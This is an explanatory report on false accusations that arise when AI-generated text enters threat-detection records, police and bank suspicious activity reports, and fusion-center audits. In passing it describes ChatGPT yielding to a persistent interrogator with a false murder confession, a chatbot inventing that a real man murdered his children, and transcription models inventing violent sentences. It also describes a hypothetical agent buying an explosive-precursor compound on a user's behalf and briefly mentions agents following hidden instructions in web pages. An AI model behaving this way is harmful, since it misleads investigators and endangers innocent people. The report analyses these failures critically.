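# False accusations from AI-generated text in automated threat detection

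## What do threat-detection systems do, and what is a false attribution?

Automated threat-detection systems use software to search messages, files, payments and reports for signs of crime or violence. Banks, police forces, schools, online platforms and AI companies run these systems, and people then decide what to do about the results. The records they search now include a great deal of text written by chatbots, such as drafts, summaries, stories and pretend conversations. A false attribution happens when someone wrongly treats a text as evidence of a person's words, intentions or deeds. There are few documented cases of machine-written text causing a false attribution, and most arguments about the risk are based on older systems.

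In a hypothetical case, a man who writes plays for an amateur company asks a chatbot for a monologue in which a villain announces that he will burn down the town hall on election night. He pastes it into the notes app on his phone without a title. The app copies his notes to the provider's servers, where a program that checks for threats flags four first-person sentences that include a place and a date. An employee reads them, sees no mention of a play, and sends them to the police.

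### From collection to action

Most systems handle a case in the same five stages: collection, flagging, human review, referral and action. Collection gives the software access to material, such as an app's copy on a server, a bank's ledger or an officer's notes from the street. In the playwright's case, the harm begins at collection, because the system receives the monologue without the chat in which he asked for it.

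A flag is an automatic alert that a text, file or transaction may be a sign of danger. The software usually produces a score, and someone chooses the threshold at which it sends an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also raises more false alarms. In Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions*, Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, who study police use of AI at the University of Virginia, write that vendors and agencies set this threshold quietly, and that the uncertainty in a score tends to be lost once officers have to respond to it. Their example involves cameras, so it is only an analogy for text. In October 2025, a surveillance system in Baltimore County, Maryland, misidentified a student's bag of chips as a gun, and officers drew their weapons and handcuffed him before they found the chips.

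Human review exists to catch mistakes like that. The *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, covers intimate images shared without consent. Under the draft, reviewers decide individual cases and recheck samples to learn how well the software performs. Ofcom wants more review where false alarms are more likely, and wants firms to consider how much a wrong decision harms the user and how quickly they can reverse it.

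Reviewers can judge only what reaches them, though. In its account of how it combats child sexual exploitation, OpenAI describes experts reviewing material only after a classifier (a program that scores how likely new material is to belong to a category, such as "threat") has flagged it. The team that reads troubling ChatGPT messages is tiny and cannot keep up, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. A hurried reviewer who sees only four sentences has little chance of guessing that they are part of a play.

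A referral passes the flagged case from the organization that found it to the police or another authority. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 without breaking the figure down. Action is what the recipient or the original organization then does, which may be an arrest, a search, a closed account or just a stored record. Even if officers visited the playwright, looked at the script and left within ten minutes, their database could still hold an entry that links his name to arson.

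The same chain also catches people who are dangerous. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 based on USA Today reporting, describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend within the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, federal agents gave two months of his chats to the county sheriff, and deputies went to check on the woman. She had kept screenshots of threatening messages he had sent her. Police arrested him in May 2026, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges.

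The screenshots tied the words in the chat to conduct outside it, and most flagged texts come with no such link. According to a deputy who read the file, it held only the user turns, which the person supplies, and none of the assistant turns, which the AI writes. This format prevents anyone from mistaking the chatbot's sentences for the man's, but it also removes the replies, which in a different case might be the clearest sign that two parties were making up a story.

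### Three families of system

The term "suspicious activity report" (SAR) refers to two largely different kinds of document. A police SAR is a report about possible terrorism or crime that police or members of the public write and agencies share. The Nationwide SAR Initiative's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Process Implementation Checklist*, a guide for US police chiefs, bases its definition on "observed behavior reasonably indicative of preoperational planning" for terrorism or other crime. An officer writes up the observation and a supervisor reviews it. An analyst at a regional intelligence office, or an officer on one of the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, then decides whether it may have a link to terrorism, relying partly on personal judgment. If so, the report enters a repository that other agencies can search. The Minnesota Fusion Center says that where the behavior may be lawful,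 investigators should gather as much information as they can before they act on the report or share it.

The word "behavior" is hard to apply to text. An officer can see someone photographing the locks on a dam, but a paragraph in that person's notes is relevant behavior only if the person wrote it or asked for it, and meant it.

Banks must file suspicious activity reports (SARs) with the government about certain customer transactions. The US federal regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR) requires a report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation the bank knows of. The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect, and must keep a copy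 for five years. It may not tell the customer about the report, so a customer who is unaware of it cannot point out that a document in it is fiction. Because transactions trigger these reports, machine-written text is more likely to enter through the supporting documents than to start a case.

Fusion centers are US state or local offices where police and federal agencies pool and share intelligence, including police SARs. Mike Sena, president of the National Fusion Center Association, told Congress that there are 80 centers with more than 3,200 staff. His statement accompanies the *Written Statement of Joseph Mabin* (2026), by a Kansas City police commander. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, the federal government first promoted the centers for counterterrorism, but they soon took on any crime or hazard.

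Sena describes a success. Days before the 2026 Super Bowl, analysts in Sacramento found online posts in which a man signaled that he would fly a drone into the closed airspace over the stadium. He already had a conviction for doing the same thing in 2017, and police seized the drone. Sena also concedes that tips arrive by many routes and that no single, reliable workflow exists to combine and check them. In *Devastating Senate Committee Report on Fusion Centers* (2012), Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia, wrote that agencies that fear missing a clue pass on too much, and inaccurate or irrelevant reports clog the system. How cases end is still poorly understood. In *Supporting Efficient and Effective Suspicious Activity Reporting*, Hughes (2025) planned to follow 75 to 100 police SARs from intake to outcome and expected even that to be the most comprehensive evaluation so far.

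Content scanning is the automatic checking of messages, files or chats for illegal or threatening material. It relies on two techniques that fail in different ways. Hash matching recognizes a known file by comparing its digital fingerprint with a list of known fingerprints, while classifiers assess new material. Google's *What is CSAM?* describes using hash matching for known images of child sexual abuse and classifiers for new ones, with specialist staff confirming what the classifiers find. OpenAI scans users' uploaded images and videos in much the same way, and a human moderator decides whether a file the classifiers flag is illegal.

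Reports of such material go to NCMEC, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes them to police. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. OpenAI sent 126,597 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. NCMEC uses "referral" more narrowly than it is used in the five stages, only for reports with enough detail for police to act on. It calls the rest "informational".

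NCMEC's analysts look at an image or video at least three times before they add its fingerprint to the list that companies use, so a match is strong evidence about the file. Ofcom warns that a match is weaker evidence when a firm uses unverified fingerprints, or when it tunes the software to catch altered copies and gets more false matches as a result. Fingerprint matching doesn't help much with the playwright's monologue, because a chatbot can word the same monologue differently for every person who asks, and there is no stable list of fingerprints to compare it with. A scanner that looks for threats in prose therefore has to estimate whether a text is a threat.

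### Four forms of false attribution

Author error occurs when someone believes a person wrote text that a machine generated. The employee who believes the playwright wrote the monologue makes this error.

A meaning error occurs when the person did write or request the text, but as fiction, a quotation or a question. Suppose a detective learns about the chatbot and concludes that the playwright had it draft a statement for a real attack. The detective is right about who wrote the words but wrong about their purpose. The two errors call for different evidence, because a server log proving that the chatbot wrote the text would correct the employee's mistake but not the detective's.

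Identity error occurs when someone else makes the text appear to be the person's. A former friend of the playwright might have a chatbot write threats in his style, then post them from an account in his name. Impostors did this before chatbots existed, but they had to imitate the person's writing themselves.

Fact error occurs when someone accepts a machine's invented claim about a person as true. For example, an officer might ask a chatbot for background on the playwright and copy into the file a conviction that never happened. *AI Gossip* (2025) says that chatbots routinely make things up and argues that invented claims about people can do a distinct kind of harm. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes a generated witness statement that gave a woman average height and brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. Such details could lead officers to the wrong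 woman, and nothing in the statement marks them as invented.

Not every false alarm is a false attribution. Someone who posts a tasteless joke and gets a visit from the police is the victim of an ordinary false positive, because no machine-written text is involved. The same is true of the student with the chips. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) describes a case closer to the line. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, reported to police an entry by a woman who used Claude as a diary. According to the arrest report, she wrote that she would attack the sheriff's office. She typed the words herself, so there is no error about who wrote them. Any dispute would be over what she meant, as with the joke.

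### Measuring how often suspicion is wrong

People often confuse three quantities. The base rate is the share of all people or messages, before any scanning, that are dangerous. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a system flags. Precision is the share of flagged or referred cases in which the flag or referral is correct.

A system can have both a low false positive rate and very low precision. In a hypothetical set of a million messages, 100 are real threats, a base rate of one in 10,000. A classifier catches 90 of the threats and wrongly flags only 1% of the 999,900 harmless messages, or 9,999. Fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,089 alerts are real threats. This effect appears wherever the thing a system looks for is rare. It also explains why a "95% confidence" setting is a poor guide to how many alerts will be right. If real threats were far more common in the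 developers' test data than they are in ordinary life, the setting will make the system seem more precise than it is.

Precision also depends on the stage at which it is measured. If reviewers in that example threw out 95% of the false alerts and kept all the real ones, about 500 false alerts would remain beside the 90 threats. Precision would rise from under 1% to about 15%, but most of the referrals would still be wrong. Anyone who quotes a precision figure therefore has to say whether it describes flags, referrals or arrests.

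Machine-written text creates a further difficulty, which the usual way of testing a classifier can hide. Testers commonly run the software on texts that people have already labeled as threatening or harmless, and count how often it agrees with the labels. The villain's monologue does contain a threat, so a tester would probably mark the alert as correct, which would raise the measured precision. The alert is still wrong about the playwright, who threatened nobody, and that error appears in the figures only if someone finds out who wrote the text and why.

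## How does machine-written text end up in a person's records?

It is hard to find out who wrote a text when the record containing it names only one person. A chat account, a phone backup and a social worker's case file each belong to or describe one person, but any of them can contain text that software wrote. Such text gets there by seven main routes. At least one of these routes seems to have already led to an innocent person being jailed over fake messages. For several others, the argument rests on how the products work, and the examples are hypothetical.

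### Chat logs

A chat log stores both sides of a conversation under the account holder's name. Each entry is normally labeled as a user turn or an assistant turn, but the label is easily lost when someone pastes a reply into a notes app, crops a screenshot, or searches an exported account for alarming phrases and reads only the matches. A reader who then thinks the user typed the words makes an author error. Knowing that the chatbot wrote them but taking them as a record of something the user admitted is a meaning error.

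In an invented log, a woman training as a fire investigator uses a chatbot to practise interviews. She asks it to play a man suspected of burning down a warehouse, and it agrees. She then asks the suspect where he was on Friday night. The fourth and last entry, an assistant turn, is "I was at the warehouse. I poured petrol by the loading door and lit it just after eleven."

A program that searches her account for admissions would return that fourth entry in a file with her name on it. The entry is a first-person confession with a place, a time and a method, but it is worthless as evidence about her. The chatbot generated it to fit her request, and the "I" is a character. The chatbot had no information about her Friday night, because she had typed nothing about it. The entry would be just as worthless without the other three, but the reason would be harder to see.

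The case is harder when there was a real fire. Suppose the chatbot's reply mentions the loading door, and the police have never disclosed that the fire started there. Investigators should look into how that detail got into the conversation. If the woman typed it last week, her own message is the evidence. If she never supplied it, the chatbot either retrieved it from somewhere or produced it by chance. Either way, the reply is useful only as a lead to some other record.

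Confessions of this kind are easy to produce. In *ChatGPT Just Confessed to Murder It Couldn’t Commit*, Landes describes a criminologist who questioned ChatGPT with the Reid Technique, a police interrogation method that sometimes draws false confessions. ChatGPT produced a detailed confession to a decades-old murder. The account comes from a consumer gadget site and gives few details about how the test was done, but the result fits chatbots' known tendency to go along with a persistent questioner.

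The police referrals that journalists have described in detail concern words the users typed, not machine-written text. They include the cases of a Florida man who threatened his former girlfriend and a woman who used Claude as a diary. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes the woman's messages from the arrest report.

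### Drafts and suggested replies

When someone sends a message that software drafted, it appears under their name in their sent folder and on the recipient's phone. Suppose a tenant with a broken boiler asks a chatbot to make his complaint to the landlord firmer. The new version ends with a warning that the landlord will regret ignoring him. The tenant skims it and sends it, and the landlord takes it to the police.

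This attribution is only partly false. The tenant did send the message, and the landlord has a real reason to worry. But a detective who asked why the tenant wrote "regret" instead of "complain to the council" would be wrong to infer his state of mind from that word. The tenant didn't choose it, and at most he failed to delete it, which is much weaker evidence of what he was thinking. One-tap suggested replies and autocompleted phrases raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

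Nobody can settle the matter from the message alone, because there is usually no record of how people and software put a text together. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, had to build an editor to capture it. They asked 99 people to write more than 350 texts, most of them with an AI model's help, while the editor logged every insertion, deletion and prompt. From those logs they could label each fragment as human, AI or mixed, such as a person's words that the AI had corrected. A police officer with a printed email has no such logs, though the tenant may have kept the chat that contains the earlier draft.

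### Speech transcription

Software now turns many phone calls, interviews and meetings into text, and files the text as the speaker's words. The software can get a word wrong or produce whole sentences when nobody was speaking. Either way, a reader who trusts the transcript attributes the software's words to the speaker.

Some of these transcripts go directly into threat detection tools. The Marshall Project (2025) describes Verus, which LeoTech began selling to prisons in 2017. It records calls, transcribes them with Amazon's service and flags keywords for staff. Large prison phone companies have since made AI monitoring a default part of their service. One of them, Securus, trained a model on years of prisoners' calls and messages. Its president claims the model can detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated", according to Scripps News' *Could artificial intelligence predict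 criminal behavior?*. Such a tool could flag a sentence about a killing that the transcription software invented.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) made it widely known that speech-recognition models can invent speech. The models have changed since then, but much of the public argument still uses the study's numbers. The researchers tested OpenAI's Whisper on recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can leave long pauses in speech. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds each and ran them through Whisper in April and again in May 2023. They expected invented text to change between runs more than transcripts of real speech would, so they checked by hand the segments whose two transcripts differed and were longer than the human transcript.

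Researchers confirmed that Whisper had invented text in 187 audio segments, or 1.4%. Of the 312 transcripts that contained invented text, 38% included something harmful, and 19% involved violence, sexual innuendo or demeaning stereotypes. When one speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added several sentences, including one about a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, a difference the researchers attributed partly to the pauses in aphasic speech. The true overall rate was probably higher, since the method missed invented text when Whisper produced it identically twice.

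When the researchers retested the 187 segments that December, Whisper still invented text on 12. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing on the same segments, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That inference was weak because they had selected the segments on which Whisper failed, so the test would have missed any text the other systems invented on different segments.

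Later tests contradict it. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, ran four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia systems on recordings of company earnings calls. Human annotators found invented or endlessly repeated text from every system, and the rate of invention ranged from 21% to 44% of clips. The researchers chose the clips on which the systems disagreed most, and they warn that these are not everyday rates. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four systems from other developers produced text for 25% to 36% of files that contained only noise.

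Whisper is still widely used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counts about 4.6 million downloads a month for one version, large-v3, and found that it produced words on 26 of 42 clips of empty-room noise and on 97% of 600 music clips. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes the same tendency and lists the phrases Whisper most often invents, so that software can find and remove them. According to Zolkepli, this happens because half of the model is in effect a text generator that the audio is supposed to guide, and when the audio contains little speech, the generator continues with the most likely wording.

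Differences in the recordings explain most of the gap between the 1% and 97% figures, which are for roughly the same product. Zolkepli searched existing audio collections for unmistakable failures, such as transcribed words where a separate program detected no voice. These failures appeared in 54.7% of clips from YouTube videos with heavy background noise, 2.9% of clips from meetings with distant microphones, 0.4% from conference calls and 0.01% from clean read speech. An accidental voicemail recorded with a television on in the room would presumably have a failure rate near the high end of that range.

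So the 1% figure does not transfer to other settings, though people do apply it elsewhere. Pullen (2025), a law student, calculated that if two million incarcerated people each made one phone call, 20,000 of the calls would contain invented text. But the original rate applies to ten-second segments. A 15-minute call has 90 of them, and at 1.4% each, if the failures were independent, about 72% of calls would contain at least one. That is not a forecast either, because Whisper improved during 2023, and Verus uses Amazon's transcription, which produced no invented text in the one small test that Koenecke and colleagues gave it. A usable figure would have to be measured on prison calls.

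Most of the invented text is also ordinary. Barański and colleagues found that ten stock phrases, such as "thank you" and "okay", made up 55% of a system's inventions on average. Even so, in the three systems that mostly inserted trivial words, a language model judged that more than a quarter of the inventions badly distorted the meaning. Software that looks for such errors helps only a little. The team's best detector caught 58% of the faulty Whisper transcripts, and 46% of its alarms were false.

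Mishearing probably matters as much as invention, because it is far more common. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*, tested a variant of Whisper on existing recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, made in a quiet room with good microphones. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most of the wrong words sounded like the right ones, and most changed the meaning. They have in mind swaps like "gum" becoming "gun". In 69 places the researchers could not make out what a speaker had said, and the software supplied words for 57 of them without marking them as uncertain.

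Automatic transcripts of police radio are much worse. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (Molloy, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared transcripts from three speech recognition systems with human transcripts of Baltimore police communications. The best system made about one error for every two words spoken, and it tended to miss the codes officers use. From machine transcripts alone, the researchers could get statistically sound counts for only 43% of the police terms they were interested in. A keyword search of transcripts like these will miss real threats and flag false ones.

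The usual safeguard is for a person to check the transcript against the audio. Harrington and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which seeing a transcript changed what listeners heard. An officer who replays an unclear recording with "gun" already on the screen may well hear "gun". Having someone transcribe the passage without seeing the machine's version would be safer, but it would use up much of the time the software saved. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tried automated transcription of calls, with summaries and draft reports, and then stopped.

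### Summaries and memories

A summary makes the problem worse, because the reader no longer has the speaker's words. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities who had used AI tools to transcribe and summarize meetings. Social Work Today's *‘Biased outputs’ and ‘hallucinations’* (2026) recounts one interview about a tool that had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation", though the social worker insisted that the client had never talked about anything of the kind.

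A note like that goes into the council's file under the client's name and looks like a professional's observation. The factual error could prompt a crisis visit or affect a decision about someone's children. The social worker caught this one because they had been in the room, but a colleague who opened the file a year later could not have.

This is one worker's recollection, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. Almost all the social workers reported benefits, which suggests that the tools will stay in use. Writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) also expects them to free up time for clients, provided that someone reviews the output properly. But Harrington and colleagues note that people who use a summarizing tool may check only the summary. Their example is Justice Transcribe, which the UK's Ministry of Justice uses for probation meetings. The ministry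 publishes how many meetings the tool has summarized and an estimate of the time saved, but no measure of accuracy.

Some chatbots also write notes about their users, often called memories, and use them in later conversations. In a hypothetical case, a crime novelist spends a month asking how a character might poison her husband. The assistant saves a one-line memory that the user is interested in poisons that are hard to detect. The note is written in the third person and doesn't mention a novel. Anyone who finds it in her account would be reading the software's misinterpretation of her questions. The old chats would clear this up, but she may have deleted them without deleting the memory.

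### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task with little supervision, in several steps such as searching, writing to people and paying for things. Suppose a retired farmer asks one to find the cheapest way to clear forty tree stumps. The agent reads about chemical stump removers, emails three suppliers about bulk discounts, and orders several sacks of a compound that is also used in explosives. The farmer reads a two-line report that the order is on its way.

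The searches are now in his browser history, the emails in his sent folder and the purchase on his card statement. An analyst who combined these records would see a man who had researched an oxidizer, approached several sellers and bought in quantity. He did none of it himself, though he asked for the result. The analyst would wrongly attribute actions as well as text to him, making an author error about the searches and emails and a meaning error about the purchase.

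An analyst can sometimes recognize a chatbot's prose, but a card payment looks the same whether a person or an AI agent made it, so nothing in the record would prompt the analyst to ask. Because an agent's payment is a transaction, it can by itself lead a bank to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Agents can also act on instructions hidden in a web page or an email, in which case the person named in the record did not ask for the result.

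### Messages made to frame someone

The errors described so far are accidental, but people also fake messages on purpose, and these fakes have led to police cases. A fake usually starts as a screenshot on the accuser's phone, then reaches a school or the police under the accused person's name. Anyone who believes it makes an identity error by attributing the message to someone who didn't write it.

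The clearest case dates from October 2026. 快科技's *15岁少女用AI修图* (2026), a Chinese article on a Florida sheriff's announcement, describes an email to a high school with a screenshot of an Instagram post that threatened a shooting and appeared to come from a male student's account. Investigators interviewed him, concluded that he had not posted it, and traced the email to his 15-year-old former girlfriend. She admitted sending it and knowing that AI had altered the image. The police cleared him in less than a day, the school did not punish him, and she faces three charges. The sheriff's office did not explain how investigators recognized the edit, so the case offers little guidance on detecting a better fake.

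Another Florida case went much further, and accounts of it differ. In November 2024 police arrested a woman on a battery charge after a former partner accused her, and a court order barred her from contacting him. He then produced a text message that he attributed to her, and police jailed her for breaking the order. WFTV, an Orlando television station, reports that she spent 24 hours in jail, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists two days. *Innocent woman jailed after alleged fake AI texts*, a news digest from The Gentle Light, reports that officials later reviewed phone records, prosecutors dropped the contact charge in early 2025, and a court acquitted her of battery that December.

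That outcome supports her claim that she never sent the text, but the claim that AI made it has less support. LaGrone's *AI-generated videos, pictures and sound are posing a challenge for courts* presents it as the woman's own account, WFTV reports that investigators concluded only that someone may have fabricated the evidence with AI, and the database uses the word "purportedly". People can also fake texts without AI. NBC Miami reported that prosecutors accused a woman of writing threatening messages and passing them off as those of a man she had met on a dating app, in order to get a restraining order against him. Its report does not mention AI.

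A Turkish case from 2024 is even weaker evidence. Someone in Eskişehir accused a businessman of sending threats on WhatsApp. The businessman said that the messages were AI fakes and that his accuser had demanded 100,000 lira to drop the complaint. The main English-language record is an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Generated Fake Messages Used in Extortion Scheme*. Its explanatory notes, which the OECD marks as AI-generated, present the fabrication as fact, while several of the Turkish headlines listed beneath them call it a claim.

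AI-generated voices can also put false threats in a person's records. The AI Incident Database lists a Telegram channel that sold false emergency calls made with these voices. The calls sent armed police to schools and private homes. In one, the fake caller told a police department that they wanted to confess to a crime and had planted explosives in a local school. Police then have a recording, a transcript and a dispatch log that link the threat to an address. If the caller poses as the person who lives there, the threat is wrongly attributed to the resident. A call that impersonates no one still endangers people, but it doesn't attribute the words to anyone in particular. eWeek's *AI Deepfakes Create Terrifyingly Realistic Death Threats* (2025) mentions FBI warnings that such calls are increasing but gives no count.

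### Claims about real people

In the last route, a chatbot makes up the accusation itself, without a forger or any text by the accused. When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, it falsely said he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third, and received a 21-year sentence. It also gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. *AI hallucinations* (2025), by the Vienna-based privacy group noyb, describes the complaint the group filed for him with the Norwegian data protection authority. noyb argues that OpenAI broke the rule in EU data protection law that personal data must be accurate. The BBC also covered the case in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

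Text like this is saved in the chat log of whoever asks, so the person it describes may never learn of it. A reader who believes it makes a fact error, and readers are more likely to believe it because the details about the town and the children are true when checked. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about a person and no longer repeats the story. noyb is not satisfied, because the false information may remain in the model. In an earlier dispute over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could block such data for certain prompts but could not correct it.

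According to noyb, the harm was the man's fear that someone might read the story and believe it. The group names no employer or police officer who did. The text would become an accusation only if someone with power over him read it.

### How well documented are the routes?

Messages made to frame someone have the strongest evidence of leading to false accusations. The Florida school case involved a false threat, an innocent suspect, a police inquiry and an admission that AI altered the image. The jailed woman's case shows how much damage a fake text can do, though AI's role in it remains uncertain. Transcription errors come second. They have been measured far better than the other routes, on tens of thousands of clips, but there is no documented case of an invented or misheard sentence leading police to a speaker. Chatbot claims about real people rank third because a chatbot did produce the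 Norwegian text, but nobody is known to have acted on it. Summaries come fourth, supported only by one social worker's recollection.

The ChatGPT murder confession shows that an assistant turn can contain a false admission, but not that anyone has held one against a user. The tenant's email, the novelist's memory note and the farmer's order are invented examples. The farmer's order deserves the most attention of the three, because agents leave the kind of record that investigators have least reason to doubt.

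## What have audits of suspicious activity reports and fusion centers found?

A false confession in a chat log does little damage until an organization stores it under someone's name and shares it. Police forces and banks have been deciding whether to store and share other kinds of weak evidence for decades, and auditors have examined how well they do it. None of the audits covered machine-written text, but they show that it can take little to start a report on someone, and that the people who file reports seldom learn whether they were right.

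### The thresholds for keeping a report

US police work with two thresholds. The stricter one is in *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies* (2009), a federal regulation cited as 28 CFR Part 23, which governs intelligence databases funded under a 1968 crime-control law. Police may keep information about a person in these databases only if they have reasonable suspicion, meaning enough facts to give a trained officer a basis for thinking it reasonably possible that the person is involved in a "definable criminal activity or enterprise". The information must also be relevant to that crime.

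Other parts of the rule would help anyone affected by a false attribution. Agencies must label entries with a level of confidence, record who received them, and review them within five years. They must also destroy anything misleading or unreliable and tell recipient agencies of any correction. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026.

Police SARs fall outside it. Their "reasonably indicative" test comes from the *ISE-SAR Functional Standard* of the Information Sharing Environment, a federal program for sharing terrorism information. In a 2017 ruling on the standard, Judge Richard Seeborg noted that both sides agreed this test was the less demanding one.

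An example in the Nationwide SAR Initiative's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Indicators and Examples* shows the gap between the two standards. A tour bus company reports a man who was not a passenger but asked a driver at a national monument many probing questions about how much fuel the bus held, and where and how often it refueled. The driver became very concerned. Under Part 23, an officer would have to say which crime the man might be involved in, and the questions alone don't point to one. He could be planning an attack, researching a thriller or thinking of starting a bus company. Under the looser standard, it is enough at first that the questions went beyond mere curiosity and would make a reasonable person suspicious. The initiative says this kind of behavior needs more information during vetting, so the report should not go straight into a national database, but there is still a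 report describing him.

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) can contain little evidence of a threat. Travelers United, a travelers' advocacy group, has published the wording of police SARs from Galt, California. In 2012, officers there stopped a man who was photographing an overpass under construction. He told them that he owned a photography business and liked taking pictures of bridges. Another man said he was a train enthusiast who had been following a train. Both reports include the innocent explanation, but the officers filed them anyway. *Suspicious Activity Reporting Categories* notes that activities of this sort are generally protected by the First Amendment, and that officers should not report them without specific facts suggesting that the behavior isn't innocent.

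Officials defended the lower bar by arguing that a uniform test based on behavior would produce better reports, discourage profiling by race or religion, and let analysts "connect the dots" without being overwhelmed by material. People named in police SARs sued and lost twice. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the standard. According to Courthouse News, the court reasoned that a police SAR is not "criminal intelligence" because no investigation produced it, and that the lower bar was meant to widen the pool of information. This reasoning has some merit, since requiring reasonable suspicion for every tip would exclude the information from which such suspicion is built. The uncomfortable consequence is that the less the police have checked a claim about someone, the looser the rules for sharing it. Neither court ruled that this was a wise balance. Seeborg wrote that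 such objections were policy arguments, and that a challenge under administrative law needed something more.

Text enters this system mostly as an "expressed or implied threat", which the Nationwide SAR Initiative defines as communicating a spoken or written threat to commit certain serious crimes. Its examples are a menacing phone call and a letter containing white powder. The playwright whose notes app copied a villain's monologue to a server had not communicated a threat to anyone, and an analyst who knew that should reject the report, but one who received only the four sentences would not know it. The initiative also lists threats under "defined criminal activity", not in the group that needs more information during vetting. Analysts are therefore explicitly told to find out more about someone photographing a bridge, but not about a threatening paragraph. That makes sense for the letter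 containing powder, where the threat is itself the crime, but much less sense when nobody has established who wrote the paragraph.

### The 2012 Senate investigation

The most detailed public check on what fusion centers produce is still a 2012 Senate investigation. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent two years on it and published a 146-page report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). The subcommittee's staff read the draft intelligence reports that Department of Homeland Security (DHS) officers had written from fusion-center information from April 2009 to April 2010. These drafts were a later product than police SARs, and DHS officers wrote them for other federal agencies to use.

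DHS never published 188 (31%) of the 610 drafts, often because they contained nothing useful or might have violated civil-liberties guidelines or the Privacy Act, the law on how federal agencies handle personal records. The subcommittee found some connection to terrorism in 94 of the 386 unclassified reports that DHS did publish. Much of the rest concerned ordinary crime such as drug smuggling. The staff found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat.

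Some of the drafts were about texts, including a leaflet in which a motorcycle club advised its members to be courteous if the police stopped them. Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers* mentions another draft about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books. A DHS reviewer objected to that one because writings are protected speech unless something in them indicates planning or advocates violence or another crime. This test works well for a reading list, but it would not protect the playwright, whose monologue does describe a plan. The test relies on the assumption that the words in the report belong to the person in the report, which was usually safe in 2010.

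The 31% is the share of drafts that reviewers rejected as useless or legally doubtful, not the share that made false accusations. Nobody checked whether the people named had done anything, so a rejected draft could have been true and a published one false. The reports uncovered no terrorist plot in 13 months, but this is weaker evidence of failure than critics suggest, because plots are rare and even a good system might find none in that time. Still, in this period no foiled attack offset the reports' harm to the people named in them.

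The subcommittee's findings on how DHS handled the drafts and the officers who wrote them matter more for false attribution. Reviewers stopped some drafts from circulating, in some cases over privacy concerns, but DHS kept the cancelled drafts for a year or more. The officers received about a week of training before DHS sent them to the centers. The ACLU's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark with Statement* puts their training on privacy and civil liberties at two hours. DHS did not sanction officers who repeatedly submitted useless or possibly unlawful drafts.

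DHS rejected the report. According to Security Magazine, it said the findings were outdated and inaccurate, and focused on the information the centers produced while ignoring what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. The subcommittee's parent committee credited the centers in a statement with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". Homeland Security officials had also credited them with helping to uncover the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway.

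The criticism that the report was outdated has some force, since the newest draft was more than two years old when the report came out. The argument from successes is weaker, because a fusion center can help with an FBI investigation that is already under way, for example by looking up a license plate, without its own reports having raised the alarm. Both sides can be right about the successes, but this kind of help isn't evidence that the centers' reports on other people are accurate. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that sided with the subcommittee, raised a more serious problem. Fusion centers also send reports directly to local and regional police, and there was no way to know how many of those had the same faults. The subcommittee saw only the reports that reached DHS, where someone was checking them.

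### Later audits of the centers

Most later audits have looked at procedures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the police SAR system in *Information Sharing* (2013). By then, nearly all fusion centers and 53 federal agencies were taking part. The state and local officials GAO interviewed generally said the process worked well, but they could use more feedback from the FBI. GAO also found that the government was running two systems for the same job. Submissions and use of the reports were growing, but the Justice Department had no plans or time frames for measuring what the reports achieved for security.

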